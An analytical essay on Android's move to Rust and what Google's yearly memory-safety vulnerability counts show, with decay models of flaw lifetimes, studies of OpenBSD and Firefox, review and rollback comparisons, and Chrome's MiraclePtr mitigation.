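Google joined the new Rust Foundation in February 2021, and in April its Android team announced that programmers could use Rust for the operating system itself. Much of Android was already written in Java, but neither Java nor Kotlin was an option for its lowest layers. The team said that rewriting the existing tens of millions of lines of C and C++ was not feasible, even if every Android engineer worked on it. It wanted to use Rust for new code, where most of the memory bugs were.

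Google's *Integrating Rust Into the Android Open Source Project* (2021) describes much of the 18 months of preparation that preceded the announcement. Rust programmers normally use Cargo, a tool that collects the libraries a program needs and runs the compiler. The Android team bypassed Cargo and had Android's own build system call the compiler directly, because Cargo would have built C libraries outside Android's controls and compiled some Rust libraries several times.

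This decision led to others. Many Rust libraries come with a script that runs during compilation and can do anything on the build machine. The team avoided these scripts and wrote replacements where it needed them. Rust also normally copies a library into every program that uses it, which wastes memory on a phone. The engineers made programs share one copy instead, and patched outside libraries that did not support this. They also worried that leaving Cargo would cut them off from other Rust programmers, and they tried to contribute their changes back to the original projects.

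### Government guidance

Governments began calling for memory-safe languages after these decisions. The US National Security Agency did so in 2022 (Malwarebytes, *Android is slowly mastering memory management vulnerabilities*, 2022), and the White House followed in February 2024. "I would have never believed this," Kern said on OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS* (2024). CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote of a "vicious cycle of constantly creating and applying fixes", and in June 2025 it issued joint guidance with the NSA on memory-safe languages.

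These documents are recommendations and do not oblige a private company to change language. They may have helped engineers at other firms win budget arguments. Mozilla, Microsoft and Google began their work before the documents came out, so the documents can't have prompted it.

### Builders and breakers

In computer security, people can make their names by breaking into a well-known product, but preventing a flaw gives them nothing comparable to show. If the move to memory-safe languages did not depend on the prestige of breaking things, that would be encouraging for anyone who hopes to make a similar change in another field.

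Language designers and build engineers did most of the work. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025), which reported that memory errors had fallen below 20 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities, closes by thanking the Android Rust team. Mozilla's engineers wanted a faster browser. According to Miller's data, the number of flaws that attackers exploited had fallen steadily since 2010 while the number Microsoft had to fix kept growing, so Microsoft was not reacting to a rise in attacks. Because flaws that never appeared cannot be counted directly, the Android team could only estimate in Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022), from the usual rate of flaws in its C and C++ code, that Rust had probably prevented hundreds.

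But the counts that persuaded the vendors came from people looking for flaws. Microsoft's 70 per cent is a share of reported flaws. Android's count combines reports from Google's bounty programme with internal ones, including bugs that fuzzers found. XSS was the most common web flaw in the reports Google paid for when Kern described the defence against it in 2014.

Exploitation also helped set vendors' priorities. Memory errors made up 78 per cent of the flaws that attackers were known to have used against Android devices over several years. In 2022 they were only 36 per cent of the vulnerabilities in Android's security bulletins but 86 per cent of the critical ones. Severity ratings are partly predictions of what an attacker could do, and Hosfelt described Mozilla's as educated guesses about exploitability. Some of the people who argued for the change had experience finding or exploiting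 flaws. Miller came from Metasploit, and Ben Hawkes, who led Google's flaw-hunting team Project Zero, welcomed Microsoft's admission that mitigations and sandboxes would not be enough.

Relying on breakers may also have distorted the counts. A fuzzer easily detects a memory error because a sanitizer halts the program, but a missing permission check usually causes no crash. Memory errors could therefore be a smaller share of all flaws than of the flaws people find. This distortion matters less when a vendor is deciding what to prevent first, because attackers use similar tools and tend to find the same flaws.

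The claim is therefore true of the building work, but not of the choice of what to build. The engineers wanted speed, lower costs and fewer interruptions, and there is no sign that they needed the fame that comes from breaking systems. But vendors used breakers' findings to decide which flaws to prevent, and they still rely on breakers to judge the results, because a count near zero means little unless capable people are looking for flaws. Hoare argued for bounds checks in 1980 on grounds of everyday reliability, yet systems programmers kept writing C for another four decades, partly because no safe language was fast enough. When Microsoft and Google did make their public case for Rust, they used counts of security flaws, which they had because people had looked for ways to break their products.

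## Android's memory-safety counts since 2019

Google counted 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android in 2019, the year the team began moving new code to memory-safe languages. The count fell to 85 by 2022 and rose slightly in 2023, when people reported unusually many flaws. After the September 2024 bulletin, Google had counted 27 for that year and projected 36 for the full year by scaling nine months up to twelve. Memory errors fell from 76 per cent of all Android vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024, and dropped below 20 per cent for the first time in 2025.

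The figures for 2024 and 2025 are less firm. The Hacker News (2025) put the 2024 count at fewer than 50, which fits Google's projection but isn't an exact number. For 2025, Vander Stoep's mid-November post gave only the share, which he called "very likely close to final" because Android has a 90-day window for patches. Presumably Google already knew about most of the flaws it would fix by the end of the year.

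### What the bulletins list

Google announces these flaws in the Android Security Bulletin, which lists what phone makers must fix before they can label a device up to date. Google's count covers only flaws rated critical or high, the top two of four grades.

The bulletins also list flaws in chip makers' software, so their totals don't show how many flaws are in Android itself. Google's *Android Security Bulletin* (2026) for March has 116 entries in its main tables: 50 for Android's framework and system layers, 15 for the kernel, and 51 for parts from chip and device makers such as Qualcomm and MediaTek. CyberScoop's *Google addresses actively exploited Qualcomm zero-day* (2026) put the total for the same bulletin at 129, the most in any month since April 2018. The difference seems to come mostly from a dozen flaws that Google lists twice, once by layer and once by the component that receives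 the update.

Chip makers also differ in how much they disclose in the bulletins. According to *Vulnerability, Where Art Thou?* (2024), a study of Android chipsets, the bulletins included 35 per cent of known chipset flaws in 2019, 59 per cent in 2021 and 25 per cent in 2023. The share fell after 2021 because a growing number of flaws were in MediaTek and Unisoc chips, and those companies do not publish all their flaws in the bulletins.

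Google's descriptions suggest that it calculates its percentages from only some of the flaws in the bulletins. If it used all of them, the percentages would shift whenever a chip maker changed its publishing habits. In 2022 Google mentioned only flaws that came through its reward programme or from its own staff, and in 2025 only code in the Android platform, whether Google wrote it or took it from open-source projects. Neither description explicitly excludes the chip makers.

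### Count and share

The published counts show that memory errors' share of flaws did not fall to 24 per cent only because other kinds of flaw became more common. If memory errors had stayed at 223 a year, the other flaws would have had to rise from about 70 to about 700 to produce that share.

Google's figures can also be used to work out what happened to the other flaws. Dividing each count of memory errors by its share gives the total number of flaws, and subtracting the memory errors leaves the rest. Google does not publish the last two columns of this table, which are calculated this way and could be off by a few flaws because Google rounded the shares.

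| Year | Memory-safety flaws | Share of all flaws | All flaws (derived) | Other flaws (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% | 293 | 70 |
| 2022 | 85 | 36% | 236 | 151 |
| 2023 | slightly more than in 2022 | lower than in 2022 | more than 236 | more than 151 |
| 2024 | 36 (projected) | 24% | 150 | 114 |
| 2025 | no count given | below 20% | | |

The derived totals are valid only if each count and its share refer to the same set of flaws. The derived total for 2022 is 236, close to Google's own figure. Google wrote that the bulletins had held somewhat steady for four years at around 20 vulnerabilities a month, or 240 a year. The derived total for 2019 is 24 a month, roughly in line with that. The 2024 total is only 12 or 13 a month, and Google gave no separate total to compare it with. If Google narrowed its definition after 2022, part of the fall from 151 to 114 could be an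 artefact of that change.

While memory errors fell, the number of other flaws roughly doubled from 2019 to 2022, and in 2024 it was still about 60 per cent higher than in 2019. This isn't surprising, since a memory-safe language doesn't prevent a missing permission check and Android kept growing. Most of the functions Android offers to apps are written in Java, where Google says the flaws are largely logic errors. The total number of flaws still roughly halved, entirely because of the drop in memory errors.

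Dark Reading's *Memory-Safe Code Adoption Has Made Android Safer* (2024) described the projected count of 36 as roughly half the previous year's. If the 2023 count was a little above 85, the drop was closer to 60 per cent. Chance can easily move a count of 36 by about six in either direction, but this drop is far too large to be explained that way.

The 2025 figure is less informative. A share below 20 per cent means fewer than one memory error for every four other flaws. If there were again 114 other flaws, Google found at most 28 memory errors. But if there were more than 144 other flaws, there could have been 36 or more memory errors, in which case the count did not fall.

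### A new schedule and a surge of reports

The bulletins have become harder to follow from month to month. According to Android Enterprise's *Change in cadence of Android Security Bulletins* (2025), Google planned, from July 2025, to publish full bulletins only in March, June, September and December. Bulletins in other months would list only urgent flaws, such as those that attackers were already using. Google listed no flaws in July 2025, although Android Authority noted that Samsung and Qualcomm each published several of their own that month. Google listed 120 in September, none in October and 107 in December. It holds less urgent fixes for the next full bulletin, so yearly totals should still be roughly comparable with earlier ones.

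CyberScoop reported that a Google spokesperson, asked about the months with few flaws, credited Android's "extensive platform hardening", including its use of Rust. The new schedule is a much better explanation for a month with no flaws.

The totals for 2026 are high and erratic. Google fixed 25 flaws in October and 216 in November, according to *2026年11月のAndroidセキュリティ情報、216件の脆弱性* (2026), a report on the Japanese software news site 窓の杜. The November total was that high even though November is not one of the months for a full bulletin. Abdullahi (2026) noted in *Google Fixes 216 Android Vulnerabilities* that one of the 216 was a critical flaw that let an attacker run code on a phone remotely, without its owner doing anything.

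The bulletins' totals don't show that memory errors are back, because the bulletins classify a flaw by what an attacker could gain from it, such as running code or reading private data, and not by the programming mistake behind it. People are also searching for flaws much harder than before. The Star's *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026* (2026) reports that Google fixed 433 security bugs in one update to Chrome, against 11 in the equivalent update a year earlier. Chrome's code can't have worsened that much in a year, and its director of engineering attributed the pace to better AI models and Google's investment in using them.

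Any memory-safety count for 2026 will have the same problem, because it will depend on how hard people looked as well as on how many errors there were. Memory errors may even be prominent among the newly found flaws. *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Google's finding that flaws discovered by AI are more likely than others to allow remote code execution. On Android, nearly all remotely exploitable flaws have been memory errors.

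### Google as judge of its own figures

All of these counts and shares come from Google, which decides whether a report describes a real vulnerability, how serious it is and whether to class it as a memory error. Google is also one of Rust's main backers, so it has an interest in the outcome.

In *justafewbugs*, the security researcher Li-Yates (2026) describes how a flaw could go uncounted. Li-Yates sent Google 95 reports in a year and was paid $250 in total. Li-Yates compared the reported functions with those in Google's current software and found eight flaws that Google had fixed after closing the reports as duplicates or as not vulnerabilities. The fixes added things like a missing bounds check or permission. Li-Yates is in a dispute with Google over rewards, and nobody has confirmed the account. Some of the eight flaws may have entered the bulletins through another person's report. But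 if Google fixes some flaws without listing them, its counts are too low.

That alone would not produce the trend. If Google had always left out the same fraction of memory errors, every year's count would be too low by that fraction, and the fall from 223 to 36 would be just as steep. To produce the fall, Google would have had to leave out a much larger share of them each year while listing more flaws of other kinds. Outsiders could check some of this by hand, because the bulletins link to the code changes that fixed the open-source flaws.

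### Severity and remote reach

The fall in memory errors matters more than the totals suggest, because these errors are unusually dangerous. In 2022 they made up only 36 per cent of Android's flaws, but 86 per cent of the critical ones, as already mentioned, and 89 per cent of those that an attacker could exploit remotely. These shares imply that a memory error was about 11 times as likely as any other flaw to be critical, and about 14 times as likely to be remotely exploitable.

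Google attributed this to how much an attacker gains. Someone who gets around a permission check usually obtains one kind of data, and usually needs an app already running on the phone. An attacker who exploits a memory error can often take control of a whole process and everything it is allowed to access, then use it to attack other processes. Most multi-step attacks Google had seen used at least one memory error.

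The severity ratings are partly circular as evidence. Google rates a flaw by what an attacker could do with it if Android's mitigations were switched off or bypassed. Flaws that could let an attacker run code therefore get high ratings almost by definition, even when a mitigation would stop the attack in practice. Whether an attacker can reach a flaw remotely is more a matter of fact.

Google said in 2022 that the severity of Android's flaws was falling along with the number of memory errors, and in 2024 that overall risk had fallen. The 2024 post gave no new breakdown by severity, so the detailed evidence dates from 2022. In the March 2026 bulletin, Google classed only one of the 50 framework and system entries as remote code execution, a flaw in the media codecs, which decode audio and video. That fits Google's account, but it is a single bulletin.

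### One flaw in five million lines

Android's yearly counts combine vulnerabilities in old C++ and new Rust, so Vander Stoep estimated each language's vulnerability density, the number of vulnerabilities per million lines of code. By late 2025 Android contained about 5 million lines of Rust, and Google knew of one potential memory-safety vulnerability in them, a buffer overflow that it fixed before release. This gives Rust a density of 0.2 per million lines. Google's historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million, or 5,000 times as high, though Vander Stoep claimed only a "more than 1000x reduction".

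The caution was sensible, because one flaw is very little to base a rate on. With slightly different luck, Google might have found none or three. A standard way to allow for this is to assume that flaws turn up independently of each other, so that the number found follows a Poisson distribution. If the expected number in 5 million lines is μ, the probability of finding no more than one is

$$P(0 \text{ or } 1) = e^{-\mu}(1+\mu)$$

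The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of μ at which this probability drops to 5 per cent, so with any higher μ, finding so few flaws would be surprising. This gives μ ≈ 4.74, or 0.95 flaws per million lines. Even at that limit, the density of known flaws in Rust is about a thousandth of the C and C++ figure, so Vander Stoep's claim is about as strong as a single observed flaw can support.

This accounts only for luck, not for any flaws that nobody has found yet. If testers have found one in ten of the flaws in Android's Rust code, the upper limit rises to about 9.5 per million lines, and the advantage over C and C++ shrinks to about a hundredfold. The C and C++ figure also leaves out undiscovered flaws, but people have had much longer to search that code. Android had only 1.5 million lines of Rust in December 2022, so at least 70 per cent of the 5 million lines were less than three years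 old when Vander Stoep made the comparison.

The age of the code also affects the comparison in the other direction, because new code usually contains more flaws per line than old code, where people have had time to find and fix them. A fair comparison would use Rust and C++ code of the same age, but Google hasn't published one. Still, for Rust to match the C and C++ rate, its 5 million lines would have to contain about 5,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities, of which Google had found only one. That is very hard to believe, because Google pays outsiders to attack Android.

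The C and C++ figure is the less reliable of the two being compared. In 2022 Google said that vulnerability density was above one per thousand lines in "many" of Android's C and C++ components, and named media, Bluetooth and NFC (the short-range radio used for contactless payment). These components process data from strangers, so one would expect attackers and researchers to look hardest at them.

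The figure of 1,000 vulnerabilities per million lines can hardly be an average for serious flaws in all of Android's C and C++, which runs to tens of millions of lines. At that density, even 20 million lines would contain 20,000 vulnerabilities, and at the 2019 rate of 223 a year the bulletins would take about 90 years to list them. The figure either describes the worst components or includes many minor flaws and flaws that Google caught before release. If the true average for comparable flaws were 100 per million, Rust's advantage at the upper limit would be about a hundredfold, which would still be a huge improvement. Android's Rust code is also difficult and important. It includes the store for cryptographic keys, the ultra-wideband radio software and part of the system for running virtual machines.

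Vander Stoep also used the density to answer a common worry about unsafe code. About 4 per cent of Android's Rust, some 200,000 lines, is inside unsafe blocks. If those lines were as error-prone as C and C++, with 1,000 vulnerabilities per million lines, they would contain about 200. Even at 100 per million they would contain 20, but Google had found one.

Vander Stoep admitted not knowing exactly why unsafe Rust does so well, but pointed to the compiler checks that still apply inside unsafe blocks, the safe wrappers around them, and the special attention reviewers give the blocks. Google had described an example of such attention in 2022. The ultra-wideband code used `unsafe` only twice, and while examining those uses closely, the developers noticed a possible race condition, an error in which the result depends on the order in which threads run. They added a guard against it.

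### Review time and rollbacks

Google adopted Rust for security, but Vander Stoep wrote that the biggest surprise was its effect on development speed. In the first three quarters of 2025, Google's Android programmers added slightly more net lines of Rust than of C++, so there was plenty of both to compare.

Before a change enters Android, other programmers review it and may send it back for revision. Rust changes needed about 20 per cent fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size, and they spent about 25 per cent less time in review. Sometimes an accepted change causes trouble and the team has to withdraw it, which is called a rollback. Rollbacks can hold up other teams and lead to an investigation and new safeguards. Among medium and large changes, the rollback rate for Rust was about a quarter of the rate for C++.

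To make the comparison fair, Google included only changes by its own Android platform developers, many of whom write both languages. It compared changes within the same size class, which favours C++ if anything, because a line of Rust does slightly more on average. Rust needed fewer revisions throughout the three years Google tracked, but its lead in review time grew markedly between 2023 and 2024. Vander Stoep guesses that the team had become better at Rust.

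These comparisons are observational, because nobody assigned programmers or tasks to a language at random. The programmers who took up Rust early may have been keener or more skilled. The tasks probably differed too. Android uses Rust mainly for new components, while many C++ changes are to old code that other parts of the system depend on, and such changes are more likely to break something. Matching changes by size does not remove that difference. Vander Stoep's charts also show no margins of error, and the difference in review time is clear mainly for large changes.

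Rust's rollback rate kept falling as its use in new code overtook that of C++. This counts against the first explanation, because if Rust's results had come from a few enthusiasts, they should have got worse as ordinary programmers joined in. The difference in tasks is harder to rule out. To settle the question, Google would need to compare the same programmers working in both languages on components of similar age.

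The comparison also leaves out the hours programmers spend writing the code or learning Rust. But Google software engineers surveyed in 2022 said that Rust code was easier to review and more likely to be correct, which agrees with the later measurements. Unless the selection effects are very large, the Android team has not had to accept slower reviews or less reliable changes in return for fewer memory errors.

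## Why the counts fell while the old C and C++ stayed

In 2024 most of Android's code was still in C and C++, and programmers were still adding to it. Yet the yearly count of memory flaws had fallen by more than 80% since 2019. Google attributes the drop to the age of the code. People find and fix flaws over time, so code that programmers have stopped changing has fewer and fewer left. Most of the flaws found each year are therefore in recent code, and the count depends much more on what programmers have written lately than on how much old code there is.

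By 2021, the Android team had found that about half of its memory bugs were less than a year old, so it left mature C and C++ in place. New Rust code has to work with the old C++, so Google funded work to connect the two languages, including through a $1 million grant to the Rust Foundation.

### How fast flaws disappear

Suppose that every hidden flaw has the same chance of discovery in any given month, whatever its age. The number of surviving flaws then shrinks by the same fraction every month, as the atoms of a radioactive substance do. The share left after $t$ years is

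$$S(t) = e^{-t/T}$$

where $T$ is the average lifetime of a flaw, from its introduction to its discovery and repair. Half of the flaws are gone after about $0.69\,T$, and 37 per cent last longer than $T$.

If $T$ is 2.5 years, the share of flaws left after five years is $e^{-2}$, or 0.135. Five-year-old code then has 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code, which is the figure Google gives for the lifetimes it has seen in Android and Chromium. Google also gives a more cautious figure of 3.4, based on a study of 11 open-source projects. That study, *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022), found an average lifetime of about 4.1 years, and $e^{5/4.1}$ is 3.4. Both figures assume that programmers made as many mistakes per line five years ago as they do now.

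If the developers of a large program introduce 1,000 memory flaws a year and $T$ is 2.5 years, the program eventually reaches a steady state in which people also find 1,000 a year. The number found each year is the number of hidden flaws divided by $T$, so 2,500 flaws remain hidden at any time.

In this steady state, better searching cannot lower the yearly count for long. If a new tool halves $T$, people at first find 2,000 flaws a year. The hidden stock then shrinks to 1,250, and the rate falls back to 1,000 because developers still introduce 1,000 a year. Users are safer, since attackers have fewer flaws to find, but the vendor has as many to fix as before. This may be why years of better fuzzing did so little to reduce vendors' workload. A tool lowers the count permanently only if it catches flaws before release, so that fewer are introduced.

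If developers switch to a memory-safe language, the number of security flaws found each year falls even if nobody searches any harder. The table gives this number at various times after the switch.

| Years after the switch | New flaws stop, $T$ = 2.5 | A fifth of new flaws continue, $T$ = 2.5 | New flaws stop, $T$ = 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 670 | 736 | 784 |
| 2.5 | 368 | 494 | 543 |
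| 5 | 135 | 308 | 295 |
| 10 | 18 | 215 | 87 |

In the middle column, 200 new flaws still arrive each year, so the number found each year can never fall below 200. After five years it is 308, which is 200 plus 13.5 per cent of the other 800. After ten years nearly all the flaws found are in new code, and only a more complete switch to memory-safe languages would lower the number much further.

Real teams change languages gradually. In the simulation Google published in 2024, the code base doubles every six years, $T$ is 2.5 years, and new code moves to memory-safe languages over ten years, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. By the final year there is more unsafe code than at the start, but there are far fewer memory flaws because little of that code is new.

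### Does the model fit Android?

Google counted 223 memory flaws in 2019. If no new ones had entered Android after that year, the model with $T = 2.5$ years would predict $223 \times e^{-2}$, or about 30, for 2024. Google projected 36.

The match is suspiciously good, because new flaws had not stopped. Vander Stoep's figures for Google's own Android code show that the amount of C++ still grew every year, though more slowly from 2023. With $T$ at 2.5 years, the count would have reached 36 only if the rate of new flaws had dropped to about 3 per cent of its old level in 2019 and stayed there.

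The count for 2022 is even harder to explain by language alone. According to Google, Android 13, released that year, was the first version with most of its new code in a memory-safe language. Much of that was presumably Java and Kotlin, since only about 21 per cent of the new low-level code was in Rust and the rest was in C and C++. A generous assumption is that all new code was unsafe until 2019 and exactly half of it was unsafe from then on. If programmers also wrote about as much code each year as before, with as many flaws per unsafe line, the model predicts 145 memory flaws in 2022, but Google counted 85. The yearly count had fallen by 138, and on these assumptions the change of language explains at most 78 of that.

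This calculation is rough, and a shorter lifetime would narrow the gap. There is some reason to think Android's flaws have shorter lives. With $T$ at 2.5 years, a third of the bugs people find should be less than a year old, or about 40 per cent if the code base doubles every six years. The Android team reported about half, which in the simple model implies a $T$ of 1.4 years. The projected 36 flaws for 2024 would then be consistent with new flaws arriving at 13 per cent of their old rate, which is easier to believe than 3 per cent. But the generous assumptions would still predict 125 flaws in 2022.

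Something else probably helped too. Google wrote that the results were better than its simulation, "potentially" because it had also worked on the safety of its C and C++ code. It had extended its fuzzing and put several tools for detecting memory errors on the phones it shipped. Some of these tools caught flaws in new code before release, which lowers later counts just as writing fewer flaws does.

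Android 11 also began to give variables in C and C++ a starting value automatically, so that a program could no longer read whatever was in memory before. Google estimated that such errors had historically made up 3 to 5 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities. At the 2019 total of about 293 flaws, that is 9 to 15 a year, a small part of the fall. The fix is also imperfect, because the usual starting value is zero, and if a function's result is zero by default, the program may treat a failure as a success.

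Scudo, a `malloc` implementation that makes many heap errors harder to exploit, is unlikely to have lowered the count much, because Google rates flaws as if such mitigations were switched off. Scudo may have raised the count, since it can turn a silent overflow into a crash that somebody investigates.

The choice of which components to write in Rust may have mattered more. Google used Rust for security-sensitive parts that it would otherwise have written in C++. If new Rust replaced the riskiest new C++, the number of flaws would fall faster than the amount of memory-unsafe code.

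Google conceded in 2022 that correlation does not necessarily mean causation. But it argued that its tools alone could not explain the change, because other projects, which it did not name, had used the same tools without a major shift in the kinds of flaws they had. That comparison still supports Google's conclusion that the change of language was "a major factor". So does the fact that memory errors' share of flaws has followed the share of unsafe code in new development. Neither rules out a large contribution from the other work, especially before 2022.

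The yearly counts also depend on how hard people look for flaws. With $T$ at 2.5 years, the count can fall by at most a third in one year, even if no new flaws are added. The count was a little over 85 in 2023, so it should have been at least 57 in 2024, but it was 36. The unusually high number of reports in 2023 may have included some flaws that would otherwise have been found later.

### Lifetimes in eleven projects

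Most of the evidence for the exponential curve comes from Alexopoulos and colleagues, who collected 5,914 CVEs from projects written mainly in C or C++, including Linux, Firefox and Chromium. Version histories record when programmers fixed a flaw but seldom when they introduced it. The researchers estimated when each flaw was introduced by averaging the dates when programmers had last changed the lines in and around its fix, giving more weight to the changes that came up most often.

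The team tested the method on 1,171 flaws whose origins others had already traced. It overestimated the average lifetime by 117 days. The errors for single flaws had a standard deviation of more than two and a half years, so the team drew conclusions only from groups of at least 20 flaws.

The flaws lasted 1,501 days on average, and the exponential curve fitted well up to about 5,000 days, a range that includes 98 per cent of them. But the average varied widely by project, from 758 days in Chromium to 3,169 in tcpdump, a program that records network traffic. Within the three largest projects, memory errors lasted about as long as other flaws.

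In Firefox, Chromium, Linux and the Apache web server, the code containing the flaws that people fixed was younger on average than the code as a whole. If years of searching had not made flaws rarer in old code, the two ages should have been about the same. On its own, a large share of young flaws is weaker evidence that old code becomes safer, because most of the code in a fast-growing program is young, so most of the flaws would be young even if nobody ever fixed the old ones.

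Alexopoulos and colleagues also found that the average lifetime of the flaws that developers fixed was rising by about 43 days a year. They thought it more likely that programmers were introducing flaws as fast as ever while the code aged than that programmers were introducing fewer and mostly old ones remained. If programmers had been introducing fewer, the share of young flaws should have dropped and the curve of lifetimes should have changed shape, but it stayed exponential.

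That supports Google's decision to concentrate on new code, and it suggests a direct test of the model. If new flaws have stopped entering the code, the flaws people find should be older each year. For example, if no memory flaws had entered Android after 2019, nearly all those found in 2024 would have been about five years old or more. Google could check this by publishing the ages of the memory flaws it now fixes.

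Modern fuzzers spread through open-source projects in about 2016. The study's researchers expected them to expose old memory errors in Linux, raising the average lifetime for a while, and then to catch new errors early, lowering it. They saw neither effect. Fuzzers were still finding very old flaws years after people began fuzzing the same code, for instance in Linux's USB drivers. But the study may miss much of what fuzzing achieves, because most of the bugs that fuzzers find in Linux never receive a CVE.

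### The slower decline in OpenBSD

Older studies give less reason to expect a quick decline. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, asked whether finding flaws leaves fewer for attackers. The data could not rule out that people find flaws in a program at a constant rate for years, as if the supply never shrank.

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter replied with better data on when each flaw had entered the code. They studied seven and a half years and 15 releases of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long prioritized security. Of the 140 flaws reported, 87 were already in the first of those releases. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a larger drop than chance would easily produce.

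So old code does improve, but in OpenBSD it improved slowly. The median lifetime of the old flaws was at least 2.6 years, and could only rise as people found more of them. Exponential models did not fit the data. In Musa's logarithmic model, the only one that did, each halving of the discovery rate takes longer than the one before. The model's estimated rate fell from 0.051 old flaws a day to 0.024 over the study. An exponential curve through those two values would have a $T$ of about ten years. At that pace, code would lose only about 40 per cent of its flaws in five years, compared with 86 per cent in Google's simulation.

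The OpenBSD team's earlier audit may explain part of the decline. Before the study began, the team had fixed many flaws without reporting them, so the ones that were easy to find were probably gone. Ozment and Schechter also could not measure how many people were searching for flaws or how skilled they were, so fewer reports in the later years could mean that fewer people were looking.

*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) extended the work to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of Firefox. The density of known flaws fell over time in both programs, but the density in newly written code fluctuated with no clear improvement. The developers had not clearly become better at avoiding flaws, so most of the gain must have come from fixing old ones, as Google's model assumes.

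Their lifetimes also have a longer tail than the model's. Half of OpenBSD's flaws lasted more than 477 days. If the curve were exponential, 90 per cent would be gone after about 1,585 days, but it took 2,655. For Firefox, an exponential curve would give 1,023 days, but it took 1,547. Their method of dating flaws differs from that of Alexopoulos and colleagues, which may explain part of the disagreement. If the tail is real, the number of old flaws would fall much as Google predicts in the first few years after a change of language, but the last of them would take far longer to go.

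Shi and colleagues found that buffer overflows introduced into OpenBSD before 2011 had a median lifetime of 1,073 days, against 603 days for later ones. The comparison is biased toward showing faster discovery because the data end in 2020. An overflow introduced in 2018 can appear in them only if somebody found it within about two years, so any that lasted longer are missing.

### Lifetimes depend on who is looking

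The same bias affects every study of this kind. A flaw's lifetime can be measured only after somebody finds the flaw, so $T$ depends on the people searching and their tools as much as on the code.

*Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) showed how much the discovery of flaws depends on the people searching for them. It examined 700 releases of 38 popular programs, including Windows, Firefox and the Apache web server. In 431 of the releases, or 62 per cent, the wait from release to the first flaw was longer than the wait between the first and the second. If the easiest flaws were found first, the first wait should have been shorter. Clark and colleagues call this longer first wait the honeymoon. Its median length was 110 days, and they attribute it mainly to attackers' unfamiliarity with the new release.

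A delay of 110 days hardly affects a five-year forecast. The rest of their evidence is harder to reconcile with the model. In 77 per cent of cases, the first flaw found in a new release had also been present, undetected, in an older version. The older versions therefore had not run out of flaws, though this doesn't show that old code has more flaws per line than new code, because much of a typical release is old code.

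In Windows XP, for example, people found 28 vulnerabilities in the first year and 119 in the year when it was six years old. Microsoft had changed XP since its release, and some of the 119 may have been in newer code. But attackers had already studied the system for years, and a model with a constant $T$ cannot explain such an increase.

In the worked example, 338 of the original 2,500 flaws are still hidden five years after new ones stop, and people find them at a rate of 135 a year. A new tool that made the search five times as fast would raise that rate to about 675 a year. The vendor's count would look alarming even though no one had introduced a flaw for five years, but it would soon fall again as the hidden flaws ran out.

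It would be worse if the program also contained flaws that existing tools hardly ever detect. Another 5,000 flaws with an average lifetime of 100 years would add only 50 finds a year, which nobody would notice among the other 1,000 in the vendor's figures before the switch. Almost all 5,000 would still be there five years later, when the old code is nearly clean according to the model. A tool that could detect them easily would expose thousands, and AI tools are now searching old C and C++ in ways that earlier fuzzers could not.

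Android's falling count is thus evidence that programmers are introducing fewer memory flaws, but weaker evidence that few remain in the old code. Google left that code alone because it judged that the remaining flaws were rare and that people would gradually find them. If attackers become able to find them quickly, a vendor may have to rewrite or harden the old components that handle data from strangers, even if nobody has changed them for years.

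## Chrome, Windows, Linux and Apple: new languages and hardened C++

Other vendors also have huge amounts of old C and C++, but have handled it differently from Android. Google's Chrome team has put much of its effort into making existing C++ harder to exploit. Microsoft and the Linux developers have allowed Rust into kernels that are still overwhelmingly C and C++. Apple uses its own memory-safe language, Swift, for new code and has built memory checks into its processors. None of them seems to have published yearly figures like Android's, so it is harder to tell how much each approach has achieved.

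### Chrome: Rust parsers and MiraclePtr

A parser turns raw bytes into structured data. Under Chrome's Rule of 2, a C++ parser for web data must run in a sandbox, while one in Rust can run in a privileged process. Vander Stoep reported that by November 2025 Chromium had Rust parsers for PNG images, web fonts and JSON, a common text format for data, but he gave no flaw counts for them.

Most of Chrome is still written in C++, and Google developed MiraclePtr to protect that code against use-after-free bugs. Google's *Use-after-freedom* (2022) explains that these bugs usually arise when one programmer makes a reasonable assumption about how long an object will last, and someone else's later change makes the assumption false.

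Chrome runs web page content in a sandboxed process called the renderer, so an attacker usually needs two flaws, one to take over the renderer and one to escape from it. One way to escape is through the browser process, which coordinates the other processes and has to be powerful. Google sorted 100 recent high-severity bugs by cause, and use-after-free was the largest category in the browser process.

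MiraclePtr requires programmers to change the type of a pointer:

```cpp
Tab* tab_;            // before
raw_ptr<Tab> tab_;    // after
```

Chrome's memory allocator keeps a counter for each block of memory. A `raw_ptr` adds one to the counter when it starts pointing to the block and subtracts one when it is destroyed or points elsewhere. If the program deletes a tab while a menu still holds a `raw_ptr` to it, the counter is not zero, so the allocator overwrites the tab's memory with a fixed pattern and keeps it in quarantine until the last such pointer is gone.

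An attacker normally exploits a use-after-free by getting the program to place the attacker's data in the freed block. With MiraclePtr, the old pointer leads only to the pattern, and using it often crashes the program. MiraclePtr is a mitigation because the bug is still in the code and the compiler accepts it.

Google compared about ten designs, rewrote more than 15,000 pointers and switched MiraclePtr on in the browser process in 2022, expecting it to protect against about half of use-after-free bugs. According to Google's *MiraclePtr* (2024), excluding bugs in the sandboxed renderer, the company had since received 168 reports of use-after-free bugs on the protected platforms, and MiraclePtr mitigated 57 per cent of them.

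That figure depends heavily on which pointers Google converts. Google first converted only pointers stored as fields of objects. It then added pointers that the program saves as arguments for a function to be called later, which mitigated 39 more bugs. If those 39 are among the 96, the original version would have stopped only about a third of the 168. Google was still working on pointers in lists and in some outside libraries.

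In one year, Google identified six critical vulnerabilities in the standard version of Chrome, five of them by investigating MiraclePtr crash reports. Several months after Google fixed one of these five, its analysts discovered attackers exploiting it in another Chromium-based browser that had not yet shipped the fix.

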